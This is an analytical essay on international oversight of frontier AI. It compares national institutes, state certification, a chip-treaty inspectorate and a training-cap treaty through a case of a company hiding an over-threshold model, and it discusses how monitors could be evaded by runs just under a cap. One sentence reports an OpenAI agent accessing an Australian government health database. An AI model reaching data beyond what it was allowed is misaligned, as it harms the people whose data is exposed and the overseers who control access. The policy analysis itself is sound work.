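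The signatories of the Paris Declaration of 9 November promised to develop a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers committed to mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use", according to the text on Government.nl. Covering training and internal use matters because most testing schemes begin only when a company prepares to release a model, and the company can do a lot with it before then.

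The declaration is weaker on access. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, which leaves much of the choice to them. The signatories agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for serious incidents would help. The list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

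Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). Their officials were to hold a separate dialogue on AI in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected that dialogue to cover both a direct line for serious incidents and the sharing of testing methods (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

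On 17 November, two days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, neither side had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The main result Bessent announced from Shenzhen was that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump also told an interviewer that he and Xi favoured at least minimum safeguards for superintelligence but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

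The military promise would be very hard to verify, because an inspector would need to see how each country's forces approve an attack, and neither country is likely to allow that. The promise also doesn't limit what companies may train.

An incident line is easier to establish because it gives the other side no access. Its closest precedent is the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Both arrangements suit an accident that a government wants to contain, but they do little about a model that a government wants to hide or that a company has hidden from its own government. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis. That is a reasonable case for the line even if nobody uses it for years, since officials who already know each other may be quicker to believe a warning.

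### What governments say they want

Some governments want much more than a telephone line. In the call that the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, leaders wanted the proposed institution to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra duties begin. They also wanted companies to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents.

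The heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed the call, as did the presidents of South Africa and Kenya. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. The call leaves open who would belong to the institution, whether its experts could enter a laboratory, and what the states would do after they convened.

Two days later the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, arranged by France, which held the presidency. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and a co-founder of Hugging Face addressed the Council. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the most important decisions could not be left to laboratories in San Francisco (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, called for governments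 to license frontier AI (Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026)).

**The United States** opposes any global authority. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). He had also rejected global governance of AI in February at a summit in New Delhi, where he recalled the administration's effort to move the debate "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). His government does accept narrower cooperation, and its channel with China fits that policy. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the government was talking to allies about coordinated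 responses to some national security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)).

**China** called for shared global governance at the same Council meeting (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)), though this commits it to much less than opening its laboratories would. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, and it will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is far from an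 inspectorate.

France told the UN Security Council that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge easier to obtain. If so, frontier AI is a matter of international security and the Council may deal with it. But AI would then come before a body where France and four other states hold vetoes.

In the Paris Declaration, Britain and France committed to strict safety standards overseen by "competent national authorities". Both countries support common tests and faster warnings, and judging by that text, both would keep inspection at the national level.

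### One case for four designs

Researchers have proposed stronger arrangements, which are easiest to compare by applying each to the same case. Suppose governments have agreed on a capability threshold, such as a stated rate of success at breaking into well-defended computer networks. A company in a member state owns 20,000 H100 chips. On the figures Parshall used for detecting hidden data centres, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about ten weeks, on a site drawing roughly 20 megawatts. In the eighth week, the company's own tests show that the model has passed the threshold. The company finishes the run, tells nobody and starts using the model for its own research.

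The four designs are:

- national institutes that share tests and incident reports, as NAAIMES and the Paris Declaration have begun to do
- an organisation that certifies states and has members limit trade with uncertified ones, which Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023
- an international inspectorate backed by a non-proliferation treaty for advanced chips, which Haydn Belfield proposed in 2025
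- a treaty that caps the size of training runs, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted in 2025

| Design | Who might notice | Who would decide | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| National institutes | An employee, or testers if the company cooperates | The company's own government | Penalties under national law, and a warning abroad if the government sends one |
| Certified states | The national regulator | The regulator judges the company, and the organisation judges the regulator | A national penalty, or lost trade if the regulator failed |
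| Inspectorate and chip treaty | The regulator, or inspectors who compare reports from data centres | The inspectorate, then the countries that supply chips | No new advanced chips for the state |
| Cap on training | Monitors at the data centre, insiders or foreign intelligence | The treaty's members, on the advice of its technical body | A shutdown, sanctions and possibly force |

These outcomes are partly inference, because the proposals describe institutions in more detail than any particular breach. They also depend heavily on whether the company has deceived its government or has its help. The first two designs can deal with deception, but they can do very little against a government that is helping the company.

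### National institutes that share what they find

Under this design, the secret model might stay secret. Institutes mostly test what developers give them, and a scheme that applies only when a release is planned does not cover a model for internal use. The best chance of discovery is that someone at the company tells outsiders about the model.

Suppose 50 employees know about the result and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

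1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 64%

If fear of losing their jobs cuts each person's chance of reporting a breach to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of them reports it falls to 22%. The Paris Declaration's protection for whistleblowers could therefore help a lot, provided governments put it into law. These figures are probably too high, though, because colleagues who own shares in the same company, or who all believe they must beat a rival, may all keep quiet.

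A report would go to the company's own government, which would decide what to do. If the country has a law like the European Union's, a company with a turnover of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million. With a 22% chance of exposure, the expected fine would be at most about $200 million, and a company that expected to earn more than that from the model might take the risk.

Other countries would have no say, even if exposed to the danger. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia has no frontier developer to regulate, so it needs other governments and their companies to tell it what their systems are doing.

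A network of this kind depends on the honesty of the people it is meant to check. Its supporters reply that it already exists, takes no sovereignty from anyone and can improve each month, while diplomats might spend ten years on a treaty. Komaitis argues similarly when he asks governments to connect many centres of expertise instead of building one overseer. The reply is persuasive for accidents and honest mistakes about what a model can do. It is much weaker in this case, because the company knows exactly what it has done, and a government that sees the company as a national champion may prefer not to ask.

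### Certified states and lost trade

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would set standards for national oversight of AI and certify each country whose oversight met them. It would not license companies or individual models. To give governments a reason to seek certification, members would ban imports of goods that had uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chain, and could stop selling specialised chips to uncertified countries. The plan borrows from aviation and from the lists of countries with poor controls on money laundering.

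The organisation's own auditors would be unlikely to catch the hidden run. At ICAO's rate of 20 checks in 2025 among 193 members, the chance that auditors visit a particular country during any ten weeks is about 2%. An AI organisation could raise that chance to almost 20% by concentrating on the few countries with frontier developers and visiting each one every year. But the auditors would be reading files at the regulator's office, and the model would be in a data centre somewhere else.

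The national regulator therefore has to find the model, and the threat to the country's trade is supposed to make sure it tries. If the regulator catches and punishes the company, the system has worked and the country can keep its certificate. If the regulator had no means of finding such a run, or found it and stayed quiet, auditors might later discover the failure and the members could withdraw the certificate. All the country's exporters would then suffer for one company's secret run, as Mexico's airlines suffered for the failings of their regulator. That seems harsh, but it would give many businesses an interest in good oversight.

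A serious problem with the plan is that its trade penalty would cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers if it could not sway either the United States or China. The United States has about 75% of that computing power and China about 15%, according to the UN's scientific panel, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues. Many countries also depend on American models, and banning goods made with them might hurt those countries' own firms more than the American developer. Goods would be difficult to sort as well, since a car designed with an uncertified AI model looks like any other car.

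Supporters can answer that importers have some power when a large group of them acts together. China and the European Union, for example, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the American regulator did. This answer has some force, but two crashes had already made the danger visible. Airlines could also keep flying with other aircraft, but a country that rejected the leading AI models would have to accept worse ones.

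### Inspectors with a chip treaty behind them

Belfield's proposal also starts from national regulation. Governments would require developers to assess risks, report how they use their data centres and obtain approval for the largest projects. An International AI Agency would then monitor the national systems and make them consistent. A second agreement would give the agency leverage by barring states without a certified system from importing advanced chips.

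In the test case, the company would have to account for ten weeks of work by 20,000 chips. If it reported that the chips were answering customers' questions, the agency could ask for billing records, power data or a sample of the work to compare with the report, and might well find a discrepancy. The agency would still have to test the model to learn whether it had passed the capability threshold, because a large training run can produce a harmless model.

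The decision on penalties would pass to the countries that control the chip supply, above all the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. They could act without the Security Council and so avoid a veto there.

A ban on new chips would do a lot to keep a state away from future models and very little about the model it already has. Suppose that a state owns just enough chips for a frontier run when its supplies stop. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, then after t years the state's share of what such a run needs is:

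1 / 5^t

After two years the share is 4%. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, the state could by then retrain the forbidden model with a sixteenth of the original compute. It would be far behind its rivals but could still build that model whenever it liked.

Critics also object that the supplier countries would judge their own compliance. The nuclear treaty at least names the states with special rights and obliges them to negotiate on disarmament. Under a chip treaty, the United States could cut off other countries' access to chips and would be hard to cut off itself. China has reason to doubt that Washington would use this power only for safety. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Bessent said afterwards that American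 laboratories had to keep their lead (AsiaOne).

Belfield argues that access to chips can be a reward as well as a threat. A state that regulated its developers properly and accepted monitoring would be entitled to buy them. This would be a better offer than China has now, and existing export controls give the plan a starting point. The offer would be believable only if the United States agreed to sell its best chips to a certified rival, which would mean giving up an advantage in a competition it is trying to win. The offer may also become less attractive over time. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was many years behind.

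### A treaty that caps training

MIRI's draft treaty would stop the run long before the eighth week. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP, requires states to move larger groups of chips into registered sites where monitors can watch their use, and restricts research that would lead towards superintelligence. The United States and China would lead the coalition.

The company's run is a hundred times larger than the cap. With 20,000 chips it would pass the limit after about 18 hours:

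73 days × (10^24 / 10^26) = 0.73 days

Monitors would have most of eight weeks to stop the run before the model became dangerous, and they would need to show only how much training had taken place, not that the model was dangerous. This is the main advantage of limiting compute rather than ability, because an inspector who waits for a capability test may not act until the model can already cause harm.

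A company that knew the rules could instead run a project just above the cap, using about 200 chips and a fifth of a megawatt over the same ten weeks. Monitors at registered sites would not see it, so the treaty would depend on investigators, insiders and intelligence agencies to find it. With better methods, the smaller run might eventually produce a model as capable as the one in the test case, which is why the draft restricts research as well as training.

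The draft provides for challenge inspections at suspicious sites. If members had credible evidence that somebody was building superintelligence, they could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on the hardware, even against a country outside the treaty. No other design provides as strong a response to a government that helps a company cheat.

Striking a data centre is also the most dangerous response to a breach. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the strikes of 2025, and copies of a model could likewise survive elsewhere, held by a government that would never again let inspectors in. The accused state might also have nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb an American or Chinese data centre is hard to believe and therefore a weak deterrent.

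Most critics begin with a simpler objection, that no government wants this treaty. The United States will not accept even a much weaker global body, and a cap at 10^24 FLOP would forbid training runs that developers now regard as small. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but reply that the treaty is meant for a world in which the American and Chinese governments both fear losing control of AI. Each would then want the other to stop and would have a reason to stop too. Governments sometimes move quickly after a shock, as they did after Chernobyl, and having a text ready helps. The draft would also let people keep using existing models, so it would be less disruptive than the word "ban" suggests.

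This reply is stronger for some kinds of shock than for others. A frightening incident that did limited damage might bring the two governments together. But a government that found it was close to a decisive lead could decide the cap was a trick to hold it back.

### Why several overlapping bodies are likelier than one agency

None of these designs is likely to be built in full. Klein and Patrick predicted in 2024 that AI would get a loose collection of overlapping institutions, and events since then have mostly matched their prediction. The Center on International Cooperation sees governance advancing on three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's new universal forums.

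Countries are already joining several groups, so governments evidently do not feel that they have to choose one. The Netherlands and Kazakhstan both signed the September call and joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths that had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. The Netherlands also signed the Paris Declaration.

Pax Silica could help with inspection, although that is not its purpose. The US government plans to fund a system that records where chips and critical minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with a trial in Panama. An inspectorate would need similar records to follow chips from the factory to the data centre. If the system spreads, it could lay some of the groundwork for a chip treaty before states agree to negotiate.

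In the test case, overlapping bodies could together supply most of what a response needs without a vote in the Security Council. An employee might use a whistleblower channel set up under the Paris Declaration. A national institute could test the model with methods from NAAIMES, and the government could warn China or the United States through the incident channel. The European Commission could fine the company if it sold models in Europe, and the countries that make chips could stop deliveries.

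But nobody would have to take the next step. The institute might keep its results confidential, the government might decide that the incident was not serious enough for the channel, and the chip suppliers might never hear of it. Each body would also apply its own threshold, so a company could exceed the limit in one system but not in another, and its government could cite whichever result it preferred. Tanner and colleagues describe a split that could make this worse, in which the United States and China each gather countries into separate arrangements.

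Supporters of a single agency think this is reason enough to build one. Their case is strongest on common definitions, since two inspectors cannot agree about a breach if they use different rules. It is weaker on penalties, since even the IAEA, a single agency, depends on governments to act on its findings.

Overlapping bodies also have precedents that work, such as ICAO and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their long disagreement over Thailand did not harm travellers, and the FAA's caution was perhaps prudent. But if two AI bodies disagreed about a dangerous model, the company could keep using it while they argued.

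The September call contains a modest way to reduce this problem. To convene states when a model crossed a threshold, an institution would at first need only an agreed threshold, a duty on governments to report within a fixed time, and the right to call a meeting that no single member could block. It could start without inspectors or penalties of its own. A reporting duty can fail, as China's slow release of data on COVID-19 showed, but it would still give other governments a definite breach to point to. In the test case, they would otherwise have only a rumour from an employee.
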